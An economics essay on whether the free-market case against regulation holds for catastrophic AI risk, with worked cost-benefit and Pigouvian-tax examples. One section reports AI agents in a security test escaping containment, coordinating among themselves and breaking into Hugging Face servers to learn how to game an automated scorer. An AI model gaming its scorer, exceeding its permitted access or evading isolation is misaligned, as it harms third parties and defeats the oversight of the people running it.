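# Does the free-market case against regulation hold for the risks of AI development?

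## The free-market argument and the problem of harm to third parties

According to the free-market argument, voluntary exchange serves people better than government intervention. Economists have applied it to farming, airlines, telephones and the internet, usually concluding that a government should leave an industry alone unless someone can show a particular reason to step in. Artificial intelligence (AI) development is a hard case for that presumption. Some researchers at the frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable AI models, think these models could do enormous and possibly irreversible harm to people who never bought anything from the companies or agreed to the risk.

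### Four premises

The argument comes in many versions, but nearly all of them need four premises:

1. Voluntary exchange benefits those who make it.
2. Prices gather knowledge that no planner has.
3. Those who choose bear the costs of their choices.
4. Government intervention usually does worse than the market it replaces.

Exchange benefits both sides because either could have refused. A law firm that pays for an AI model expects it to be worth more than the fee, and the developer expects the fee to exceed its costs. Either can be mistaken, or one can deceive the other, and defenders of markets have always accepted laws against fraud.

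The point about prices goes back to Friedrich Hayek, who used tin as his example in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of buyers use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. No ministry could collect what all these people know about their own needs. The market for AI chips works in much the same way.

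Premise 3 gets less attention than the other premises, but the argument depends on it more. An investor who backs a bad company loses the investment, and a restaurant owner who serves bad food loses customers. Because people bear the losses from their own errors, those errors tend to stop without any official having to find them.

Premise 4 is a comparison. Officials usually know less about an industry than the people in it, they seldom bear the consequences of their own mistakes, and organised interests have more reason to lobby them than the unorganised public does. Economists call the resulting harm or waste "government failure".

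### Costs that fall on outsiders

A negative externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who take no part in it and are not compensated. An article in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, traces the idea to the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou and the smoke of industrial Britain. A factory owner considers the cost of wages, coal and machinery because the factory pays for them, but the neighbours bear the damage that the smoke does to their homes and health.

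This contradicts premise 3 but not the other premises. The factory and its customers still both gain from their trade. Prices still gather knowledge, except that the price of the factory's goods is too low by the value of the damage. (This could also count as a failure of premise 2, but it is the same failure, because the price adjusts once somebody has to pay for the smoke.) Showing that the market leaves out a cost also doesn't show that officials would count it correctly. Milton Friedman, an advocate of free markets, accepted what he called "neighborhood effects" as a ground for government action in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), but pointed out that governments find them hard to measure too. So an externality removes the reason to expect the market to get things right unaided, but it doesn't establish that regulation is a good idea. Deciding that requires comparing two flawed institutions,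 the market and the government.

People who agree on this still disagree about what to do. Defenders of the market presumption think intervention would usually make matters worse. Followers of Pigou would tax the activity by the amount of the harm, while followers of Ronald Coase would define everyone's rights clearly and let the parties bargain. Some libertarians reject the economic framing and ask whether anyone has the right to impose the risk. Others would leave the matter to lawsuits, backed by compulsory insurance.

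Only some losses to outsiders are market failures. The National's article lists job losses next to cyber vulnerabilities among the social costs of AI, but standard economic theory treats the two differently. A pecuniary externality is a loss that reaches others only through changed prices or wages. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a job and could have earned $60 by spending the time on something else. Software then does the job for $10, which is also what it costs to run. The translator is $40 worse off and the client is $90 better off. The same change in price causes both the loss and the gain, and together the two people are $50 better off. If governments treated such losses as market failures, they would have to stop nearly every improvement in any trade, including those that benefit the translator as a customer.

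Lost jobs are mostly, but not entirely, of this kind. Long unemployment can cause harms that wages don't reflect, such as illness or a strain on public budgets. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz also showed in 1986 that pecuniary effects can make an economy less efficient when important markets are missing, and full insurance against the disappearance of a profession is one such missing market. The client may also never compensate the translator, which raises a separate question of fairness. These are decent reasons for wage insurance or retraining, but they do not show that the developer's choice was wasteful in the way that the factory's smoke is.

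A break-in by an AI agent is different because the victim's loss does not come through a price, and no client elsewhere gains a matching amount. (An agent is a model that takes actions on a computer, such as running programs, rather than only answering as a chatbot does.)

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where companies and researchers store and share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into it, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated computing environment to contain them.

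The agents began reaching the public internet on July 8. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They used an account at another company for storage and a customer's workspace at the cloud provider Modal as a base for the attack, though Modal's own platform was not breached.

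METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, did most of the work. Redwood Research estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the test, did roughly 5%.

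The motive for the attack was minor. Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They expected it to check whether they had solved each task by the intended route, but as far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built that check.

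These details call for some caution. The investigators used AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the investigators' account. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. None of this casts doubt on the central facts, which OpenAI admits.

For premise 3, it matters who made the decision and who was harmed. OpenAI chose to run the test, and it had warnings. On June 27, an alert led its staff to agents that were misusing an internal software service, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of that service. They shut it down and added protections, and testing resumed on July 7, the day before the escape. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before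 Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. It did not learn that its agents were responsible until July 20.

OpenAI decided to resume, and a company with no say in that decision suffered a large part of the consequences. OpenAI suffered some of them too, since it had to rebuild its own compromised systems and, on July 25, stopped all training and use of the research model. Premise 3 therefore failed in part here, and how far it fails in general depends on how much developers themselves lose in such breaches and on who pays for them under liability law.

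### Estimates of much larger harms

Hugging Face could recover from the breach, and nobody died. The debate over regulation is mostly about much larger harms. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or trillions of dollars, after which recovery is possible. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture to economists, distinguishes the two by what happens afterwards. People rebuild after a war or a depression, but extinction leaves no later generation to repair anything, so the loss includes the whole of the future.

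The largest regular survey on the likelihood of an existential disaster from AI is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. It asked for the probability that future advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. When answers to three wordings of the question were pooled, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In the previous round, from 2023, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

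Individual estimates vary much more. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the developer Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The mathematician Klainerman cites two higher figures in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026): about 50%, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's figure assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so it is partly a forecast of what governments will do. The lowest and highest estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) are below 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These estimates don't all describe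 the same event, because some cover only extinction and others include a permanent loss of control.

The basis for all of these numbers is weak because the event has never happened, so there are no past frequencies to calculate them from. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and said in the same interview, "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (quoted in International Business Times Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

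The surveys have problems too. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in one journal, and about 10% replied. Its researchers think the sample probably contains too few people from the frontier developers, which now publish less. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many of the questions presupposed a doom-minded view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The answers also depend heavily on wording. In the latest round, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. Since their answers to two such similar questions differed by 56 years, their estimates of the probability of extinction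 are probably not stable either.

Estimates of the risk also depend on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard on AI risk, the typical audience member put the danger at 40% to 60% before the speakers began. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* discusses a survey in which only 3% of researchers expressed concern about existential risk, though a larger group worried about controlling future systems. The 3% figure is compatible with the AI Impacts result, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud or surveillance day to day.

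Even agreement among estimates can mislead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and got a median of 10%, with far less spread than among the human researchers. The models probably agree because they repeat the published polls.

A cost-benefit calculation should not treat 10% as a measured probability. Setting the probability to zero would also be a mistake, because a large share of the people who know the technology best do not think it is negligible, and no one has a method that would prove them wrong.

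### A numerical example

A hypothetical example of a smaller, recoverable disaster helps show how much premise 3 matters in monetary terms. Suppose an AI project would earn its developer $20bn and bring $30bn of benefits to others, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 10 million people.

Pricing deaths requires the value of a statistical life, a concept many people find distasteful at first. It is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If people will each pay $10,000 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, the value is $10m. This value summarises the trade-offs people already make when they buy a safer car or accept a dangerous job. It is not the price of any particular person, and nobody would accept $10m to be killed. The $10m figure is a round number, and the example applies it to everyone alike, although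 poorer people can afford to pay less for safety.

If each death is valued at $10m, ten million deaths come to $100tn. A 1 in 1,000 chance of that is an expected harm of $100bn. Suppose the developer could spend $5bn on a precaution, such as better containment or longer testing, that would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000 and the expected harm to $10bn.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
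|---|---|---|
| Developer's earnings | $20bn | $20bn |
| Benefits to others | $30bn | $30bn |
| Cost of the precaution | none | $5bn |
| Expected harm | $100bn | $10bn |
| Result for society | loss of $50bn | gain of $35bn |
| Result for a developer that pays for no harm | gain of $20bn | gain of $15bn |

The precaution costs $5bn and prevents $90bn of expected harm. A developer that pays for none of the harm still skips the precaution, because it would spend $5bn and get nothing in return. This happens even though no one in the example is stupid or malicious and the project, with the precaution, is worth doing for society.

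If the risk falls evenly on the world's 8 billion people, a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 million deaths adds roughly a 1 in 800,000 risk of death for each person. At $10m per statistical life, avoiding that risk is worth $12.50 to each of them, while the benefits to others come to $3.75 a head. Most people wouldn't notice sums this small, even though the project does twice as much harm as good overall.

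Adding up risks this way is crude. It treats 10 million deaths at once as no worse than 10 million separate ones, though a disaster on that scale would also wreck families, firms and governments. It also leaves out extinction, where the loss includes everything that would have come later. The Treasury's lecture describes an attempt to extend this method. The economist Charles Jones (2025) found that spending 1% of GDP every year to reduce existential risk from AI could be justified in some versions of his model even if people cared nothing for future generations. But his answer depends on an estimate of the probability of disaster, which has all the weaknesses of the surveys.

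The 1 in 1,000 chance is also an assumption, and the surveys cannot supply a better figure because they cover permanent disaster from AI as a whole, not a recoverable disaster from a single project. If the true chance were below 1 in 2,000, the project would be worth doing even without the precaution. But the precaution would still be worth taking at much lower probabilities. At a chance of 1 in 10,000, a precaution that still removed nine-tenths of the danger would prevent $9bn of expected harm at a cost of $5bn, and the developer would still skip it. Skipping it would be better for society too only if the chance were below about 1 in 18,000.

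## The case for leaving AI to markets and existing law

Many free-market economists would accept that a developer will skip worthwhile precautions if it pays for none of the harm it risks, but they would still oppose new rules for AI. They would rely on courts to keep enforcing contracts and punishing fraud, theft and negligence, and on companies having to compete for customers who can leave. They object to officials deciding in advance which models people may build or release, because they doubt that officials could know enough to decide well and don't trust them with the power.

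### What a regulator would need to know

The doubt about knowledge goes back to Hayek's 1945 essay. Hayek argued that nobody could ever collect the data that some economists thought would let a planning board run an economy. An economy depends heavily on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipping agent knows that a steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house will soon stand vacant. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly, and adding it up into statistics loses the details that made it useful. Prices let people act on what they know without reporting it to anyone.

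To judge the benefits of a new AI model before allowing its release, an official would need to know what law firms, hospitals and millions of other users would do with it. The users don't know this until they have tried the model, and the developer doesn't know either. The economics writer Noah Smith makes this point in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*. He argues that James Watt could not have predicted in 1765 most of the uses of steam power, so he could not have known whether his engine would create more jobs than it destroyed. Smith's modern example is Geoffrey Hinton, who predicted that human radiologists would disappear within a few years, but hiring and salaries in radiology boomed.

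Harms are also hard to foresee. Bronwyn Howell, interviewed in *Regulating AI* from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, points out that models develop capabilities nobody planned, so officials don't know which harms they are guarding against. They may forbid something useful or guard against a danger that doesn't exist.

Hayek limited the argument in the same essay, though. He granted that a well-chosen body of experts may command the best available *scientific* knowledge, but added that someone still has to choose the experts. Whether a model can break out of a sealed test environment is much closer to a scientific question than to the shipping agent's hunch about a steamer. Most of the relevant evidence is in a few companies' test results, which an inspector could read. Those results can mislead, and OpenAI's staff misread theirs in July. But an official needs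 far less knowledge to judge whether a model can do one specified dangerous thing than to decide what AI should be for.

Prices also reflect only what buyers and sellers know. The price of an AI model therefore leaves out the interests of people who would be exposed to a catastrophe but don't trade in that market.

### The "We Must Act Now" statement

These ideas were central to a public quarrel in July 2026. On July 13, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham published a four-sentence statement on AI and the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. The signatories said that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They named "large-scale job displacement"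 as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity. They concluded that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these effects and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people.

The text proposed no particular policy. According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), the organisers won broad agreement by keeping it short and vague, and nearly 2,000 people had signed it within days.

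Korinek gave the main reason for hurrying, which is that AI may allow societies only a few years to adapt, while steam, electricity and computers each allowed decades. He said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wanted democratic choices "rather than letting market forces play out", according to Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say ‘we must act now’ on AI’s economic impact* (2026). Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, went furthest. He thinks that developers' pursuit of artificial general intelligence amounts to a plan for pushing people out of meaningful work, and that "steering" developers away from it should come first. Acemoglu helped revise the statement before he signed it, and Smith suspects that he contributed the word "steer".

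Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, colleagues at George Mason University, surprised other free-market economists by signing the statement. Henderson, in *This is something*, agreed with the statement's forecasts but thought that "steer" sounded like government control. He was disappointed in Cowen and more so in Tabarrok, whom he considers more free-market. Kling (2026), in *Economics Links, 7/19/2026*, guessed that Cowen was showing "mood affiliation", a term Cowen popularized for choosing a view because its mood appeals.

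That is a critic's guess, and the statement lists its signatories without their reasons. Its wording gives some support to a more charitable explanation. A market economist can agree that AI "may" and "could" do these things, favour studying them, and read "incentives" to include fewer obstacles to hiring. Cowen's own forecasts are also milder than the statement. He expects AI to change jobs radically without mass unemployment, and "human bottlenecks" to limit the gain in growth to about half a percentage point a year, according to the description of a talk in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). When the Center for AI Safety called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority in 2023, Cowen's first objection, in *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, was to the word "extinction". His signature in 2026 is therefore weak evidence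 that he has abandoned the presumption in favour of markets.

The best-known objection came from John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution. He wrote on X that he was glad no policymaker had steered the steam engine, and that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Bryan Caplan of George Mason University joked, according to The National, "I favour guardrails for the people who build guardrails for awesome new technologies."

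In *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, Basharzad (2026) argued that if AI were transforming work, the effects should already appear in employment and productivity figures, and they hardly do. More than a million Britons aged 16 to 24 are out of work, education and training, which he blamed on payroll taxes, sickness benefits and the minimum wage. He accepted that genuine market failures justify intervention but questioned whether AI involves one.

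On jobs, the evidence so far mostly favours the objectors. Smith notes that American employment rates for people aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 are about what they were before ChatGPT. However, employment appears to have fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The statement was also about what AI may do over the next ten years, and steady employment under today's models can't settle that.

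### Cochrane's three steps

Later in July, Cochrane explained on a podcast of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, what he thought the signatories should have done. Economists begin with a presumption that markets work. Anyone who wants to regulate should then:

1. document a market failure;
2. show how a regulation could fix it;
3. consider how regulation itself fails and how to avoid repeating those failures.

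This is close to what any economics student learns, and one could accept it while still favouring a good deal of regulation. Cochrane complained that his colleagues had skipped the first step, naming no failure beyond the possibility that AI "could do something".

Cochrane spent most of his time on the third. He said governments usually steer a technology by slowing it down to protect somebody, such as taxi drivers from Uber and then Uber drivers from Waymo's driverless cars. When the host, Ryan Bourne, suggested advance purchases of mRNA vaccines as a counterexample, Cochrane agreed it was a great one and also credited governments with some good basic research, but he thought such successes were few. He was also suspicious of AI companies that ask for rules, because a company that has put $100bn into a model with a useful life of about six months has every reason to keep competitors out.

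Bourne told Cochrane that at least two of the signatories would require developers to convince a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it, much as drug companies must. Cochrane's main objection was censorship. He argued that a chatbot passes knowledge from some people to others, so requiring a licence to release one amounts to requiring a licence to communicate. He predicted that the regulator would start by asking the model who won the 2020 election or what happened at Tiananmen Square. China already controls its models this way.

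The danger is real where the law tells officials only to make sure that a model is "safe", because someone could call almost any answer it gives unsafe. It is smaller where the law lists the hazards, because an inspector who may test only whether a model can break into computers or help make a biological weapon has no authority to ask about elections. Cochrane would probably reply that such lists grow. They often do, but that is as much a reason to draft the law tightly as to have no law.

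Bourne also asked which risks of AI should rank above job loss. Cochrane ranked "unknown unknowns" well ahead of cyberattacks. He added that aeroplanes were dangerous at first too, but nobody needed a regulator to tell Orville Wright how to set his flaps, and people found and fixed the problems as they went along. He had developed the comparison in his essay "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax" (2024), where he doubted that a safety regulator in 1910 could have produced the rules that now govern a Boeing 737 without killing air travel. The history fits his argument reasonably well, since the United States began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under a law of 1926, 23 years after the Wrights' first flight.

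The comparison is weaker on the question of who was in danger. Early aeroplanes mostly killed the people inside them, who had chosen to fly and could stop. Manufacturers whose planes crashed lost customers and pilots. Had each test flight carried a small chance of destroying a distant city, the Wrights' neighbours would have had a much better case for interfering with the flaps. (Whether people can learn from a disaster of that size by trial and error is a further problem.)

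Cochrane made his broadest argument in the conclusion of the essay, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reprints. Acemoglu had written that social and economic relations are so complex that disrupting them can have all kinds of unforeseen consequences. Cochrane agreed but drew the opposite lesson, that regulators can't foresee the consequences either. He also asked who the "we" is in sentences about how we must strike a balance, since in practice some official will do it. He conceded that AI is not perfectly safe and will bring some changes for the worse. He would rely on competition, the rule of law and a government "of rights, not of permissions", with the press, universities and the rest of civil society helping to find problems as they occur.

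Cochrane's argument that people can't foresee the consequences of AI is a good reply to Acemoglu's hopes of choosing its direction. It is a weaker reply to worries about catastrophe, because people who can't foresee the consequences also can't know that the problems will stay small enough to fix as they come up. Cochrane also makes a forecast of his own when he closes with the assurance "It's going to be great".

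### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, has turned this attitude into a general rule. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should by default be free to experiment with new technologies and business models, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which innovators must first show that an invention is safe. The two rules differ only when clear evidence is missing, as it usually is for something new. Thierer would then let the inventor proceed, while a precautionary regulator would make the inventor wait.

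His main reason is that a policy built around the worst case prevents the best case from happening, and nobody can identify the people who would have benefited from an invention that a regulator stopped. He has applied the rule to AI in posts on the Technology Liberation Front, a group blog. When Senators Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren proposed a federal digital commission with licensing powers in 2023, he answered that it would stall American AI and let China take the lead. He saw that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments as part of a growing "technopanic".

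Andrew McAfee made a more moderate version of this case. He has written with Brynjolfsson about technology and work for 15 years, but declined his invitation to sign "We Must Act Now". In geekway's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, McAfee objected to what he calls "upstream governance", meaning new guardrails against effects nobody has yet observed. His rewritten statement kept the call to study AI's economics, said that AI would bring new risks and harms, and replaced the guardrails with "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively". This approach prepares for harms without restricting AI in advance, so it depends on institutions being able to catch up after something goes wrong, which Korinek doubts.

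Defenders of this approach can point to earlier technologies that companies made safer. According to The National, the early internet was full of spam, fraud and malware until companies sold antivirus software, spam filters, encryption and secure payments. Cars killed many people before manufacturers developed seat belts, crumple zones and airbags, and regulators in several countries were slow to follow.

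But nearly all of these inventions protect the person who pays for them. Drivers want airbags because an airbag may save their lives. Exhaust fumes harm outsiders, and the market did much less to reduce them, because a car with clean exhaust is hardly any better for its owner. American manufacturers fitted catalytic converters widely from the 1975 model year, to meet limits that Congress had ordered in 1970. Like drivers who want airbags, an AI developer's customers will pay for a model that doesn't leak their files. They have much less reason to pay for a lower chance of a disaster that would harm everybody.

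### What Hayek and Friedman allowed

Hayek, one of the founders of the tradition, saw this problem. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he wrote that the harm from deforestation, some methods of farming, and the smoke and noise of factories can't be confined to the property's owner or to people who agree to accept it for payment. He thought such cases require some substitute for the price mechanism. He also thought that banning certain poisons, or requiring special precautions in their use, was fully compatible with competition, provided that the gains exceed the costs. He warned only that needing direct rules in these cases doesn't justify suppressing competition where it can work.

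Milton Friedman's reasoning in *Capitalism and Freedom* starts from voluntary exchange. A man who pollutes a stream, he wrote, in effect forces others to exchange good water for bad. They might have agreed to this at some price, but none of them acting alone can refuse the exchange or obtain the payment. A neighborhood effect, in Friedman's sense, is therefore an involuntary exchange, and someone who defends markets because they are voluntary can't defend the polluter on that ground.

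Friedman allowed less intervention than this might suggest. He asked whether it was really infeasible to charge people. He accepted that a city might provide a park, because it benefits passers-by whom nobody could bill. He saw no such case for a national park like Yellowstone, where visitors come through a few entrances and can be charged a fee. Even where charging was infeasible, he wanted to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of each proposal, always counting the threat to freedom as a substantial disadvantage. He also argued that government action has neighborhood effects of its own, because it imposes burdens on people who never agreed to them.

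A small chance of a worldwide catastrophe is far more like the polluted stream than Yellowstone. The people at risk can't individually refuse it, and nobody collects a fee on their behalf. Neither Hayek nor Friedman wrote about a risk of this size, and we can't be confident which AI law they would have supported, but their stated principles allow for one.

### Whether catastrophic risk meets the first step

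Cochrane and Basharzad both asked where the market failure is, and they had a good point about job displacement, the risk the signatories put first. Lost jobs are mostly a pecuniary externality, an effect that works through prices and is not usually a market failure, and the exceptions hardly justify steering the technology. Of the harms the signatories could have stressed, job displacement fits Cochrane's first step worst.

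Harm to outsiders fits it much better. OpenAI's agents finished their attack on Hugging Face on July 13, the day the statement came out. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses two other incidents from 2026, one in May involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and a break-in in June at a health portal run by Australia's government. OpenAI left the RubyGems incident unreported and hasn't disclosed whether it told the European Union's AI Office about the break-in at the portal. Underreporting is a problem for anyone who would rely on existing law, because a victim can sue only after finding out who caused the harm. Smith, who opposes steering as strongly as Cochrane does, calls the security threat from AI very severe and says that "we must act on that".

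Cochrane could reply, correctly, that a few break-ins don't document a catastrophe. Nobody can document one in advance the way a statistician documents road deaths, but we can establish beforehand who would bear the losses, and that determines whether a market failure exists. A driver who races through a village at night imposes a risk on the people asleep there even if he hits nobody. If an AI developer could cause $100tn of damage and would pay for only a tiny part of it, the market leaves out most of the risk, whatever its probability. The probability determines how large the failure is, and so whether any rule is worth its cost. Catastrophic risk therefore meets the first step, unless developers turn out to bear much more of it than they seem to, but the other two steps are harder to meet.

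The second step rules out some popular proposals. A law requiring approval before release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because an internal research model carried out most of it during a test. A rule about containment and testing might have prevented the attack.

The numerical example shows how Hayek's problem affects the third step. Suppose a regulator faces 100 projects, each worth $50bn in earnings and benefits to others. Some carry the 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and the rest are harmless, but the regulator can't tell which are which. Making every developer take the $5bn precaution costs $500bn and prevents $90bn of expected harm for each dangerous project, so the rule pays if at least six of the 100 are dangerous. Forbidding all 100 gives up $5tn and avoids $100bn of expected harm for each dangerous project, so it is better than leaving them alone only if more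 than half are dangerous.

A regulator who knows very little can therefore justify a cheap precaution much more easily than a ban. Better knowledge would help a great deal. If a test could identify a single dangerous project among the hundred, requiring the precaution only for that project would gain $85bn, before counting the cost of the test. But if testing delayed the other 99 projects long enough to cost each $1bn, the loss would be $99bn, and the public would have been better off without the regulator.

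## The Pigouvian case for taxing or regulating AI risk

Officials need to know less to set a Pigouvian tax than to justify a ban. They put a price on the harm and let the developer, who knows what a project will earn and what a precaution will cost, decide how to respond. They still have to estimate the harm, but they don't have to estimate the benefits of AI.

### The gap between private and social cost

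In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Pigou argued that when an activity's cost to the person who carries it out differs from its cost to society, its price is already wrong, and a tax can correct it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of possible AI taxes, contrasts this with the classical view that taxes mainly distort markets, so governments should raise as little as they can.

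Suppose the first ton that a factory makes earns it $100 of profit, and each further ton earns $10 less than the one before. Every ton also does $35 of damage to the neighbours. Without a tax, the factory makes ten tons, because even the tenth earns $10. The last three tons earn $60 in total and do $105 of damage. A tax of $35 a ton makes those three unprofitable, so the factory stops at seven.

In general, let P(q) be the profit from producing a quantity q and H(q) the harm to others. Society does best where one more unit adds as much harm as profit, or P′(q) = H′(q). A producer who pays a tax of t per unit stops where P′(q) = t, so the producer chooses the best quantity if t equals H′(q) at that quantity. Pigou's rule is that the tax should equal the *marginal* external harm, meaning the harm from the last unit worth producing. The remaining seven tons still do $245 of damage, but each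 is worth more than the damage it does.

The charge for a risk should equal the expected harm. The hypothetical AI project from the first section earns its developer $20bn and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100tn of damage. The developer can cut that chance to 1 in 10,000 by spending $5bn.

| | Cancel the project | Proceed without the precaution | Proceed with the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
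| Earnings | none | $20bn | $20bn |
| Cost of the precaution | none | none | $5bn |
| Charge for expected harm | none | $100bn | $10bn |
| Result for the developer | nothing | loss of $80bn | gain of $5bn |

The developer now buys the precaution and still earns $5bn. No official had to order this or know that the project would earn $20bn.

This works only because the charge falls by $90bn when the developer takes the precaution. A flat charge of $10bn on every project would leave the developer with $10bn if it skipped the precaution and $5bn if it didn't, so it would skip it. Most of the practical trouble with taxing AI risk comes from this condition. (A developer that receives only part of a project's benefits may also cancel one that was worth having, which is a reason to charge somewhat less than the full harm.)

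### Jones's estimate of what safety is worth

The example covers one project and a disaster that people could recover from. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers extinction, starting from the $10m that American agencies use as the value of a statistical life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). That sum buys a better chance of living several more decades, so it is reasonable to spread it over a number of years.

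In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period of about ten years, everyone either dies or survives, and money spent on safety improves the odds. The person should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. That gives the formula

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income that goes to safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones's cautious values are 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v, since $10m is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. They multiply to 1.8%, so the share is a little under 2% of income.

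The baseline assumptions of the full version are that the risk is 1% over ten years, that no amount of money can remove more than half of it, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. These figures give no weight to future generations. Counting a future population only as large as today's raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP a year.

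Jones doesn't claim to know the right assumptions, so he ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. For instance, the initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was best in 65.1% of the runs, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 33.1%, it was best to spend nothing.

That 65.1% is a share of the scenarios Jones chose to include, not the probability that the spending is justified. The large averages also make his result look more robust than it is. If the initial risk is 0.1% and everything else stays at baseline, the best amount to spend is zero, because even the first dollar buys too little safety. So the case for spending holds only if the risk isn't tiny and there is an effective way to reduce it. Nobody has measured how well safety spending works, and Jones's figures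 for it are guesses. He also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when facing a mortality risk of around 0.3%. This comparison makes his numbers look less outlandish, though he concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

Still, actual spending is so low that the model's main conclusion would hold even if the model were badly wrong. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310bn a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. By Faivre and Cen's account, Congress provided up to $10m in the 2026 fiscal year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on AI testing. The first amount is more than 31,000 times the second, though the two aren't fully comparable, because Jones's figure would include whatever developers spend on safety themselves.

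### Why private spending falls short

Jones estimates what a society should spend, without explaining why its companies don't already spend it. Andrew Leigh, a member of the Australian parliament and former economics professor, took up that question in the lecture on extinction that the Australian Treasury published. He divides technology into dangerous capability, such as models that can attack computer networks, and defensive capacity, such as monitoring and research on controlling models. A company can sell capability, but better defences mostly benefit its rivals, the public and people not yet born, none of whom pay for them. This is Pigou's gap applied to research, and it leads companies to build too much dangerous capability and too little defence, even if everyone who works there is conscientious.

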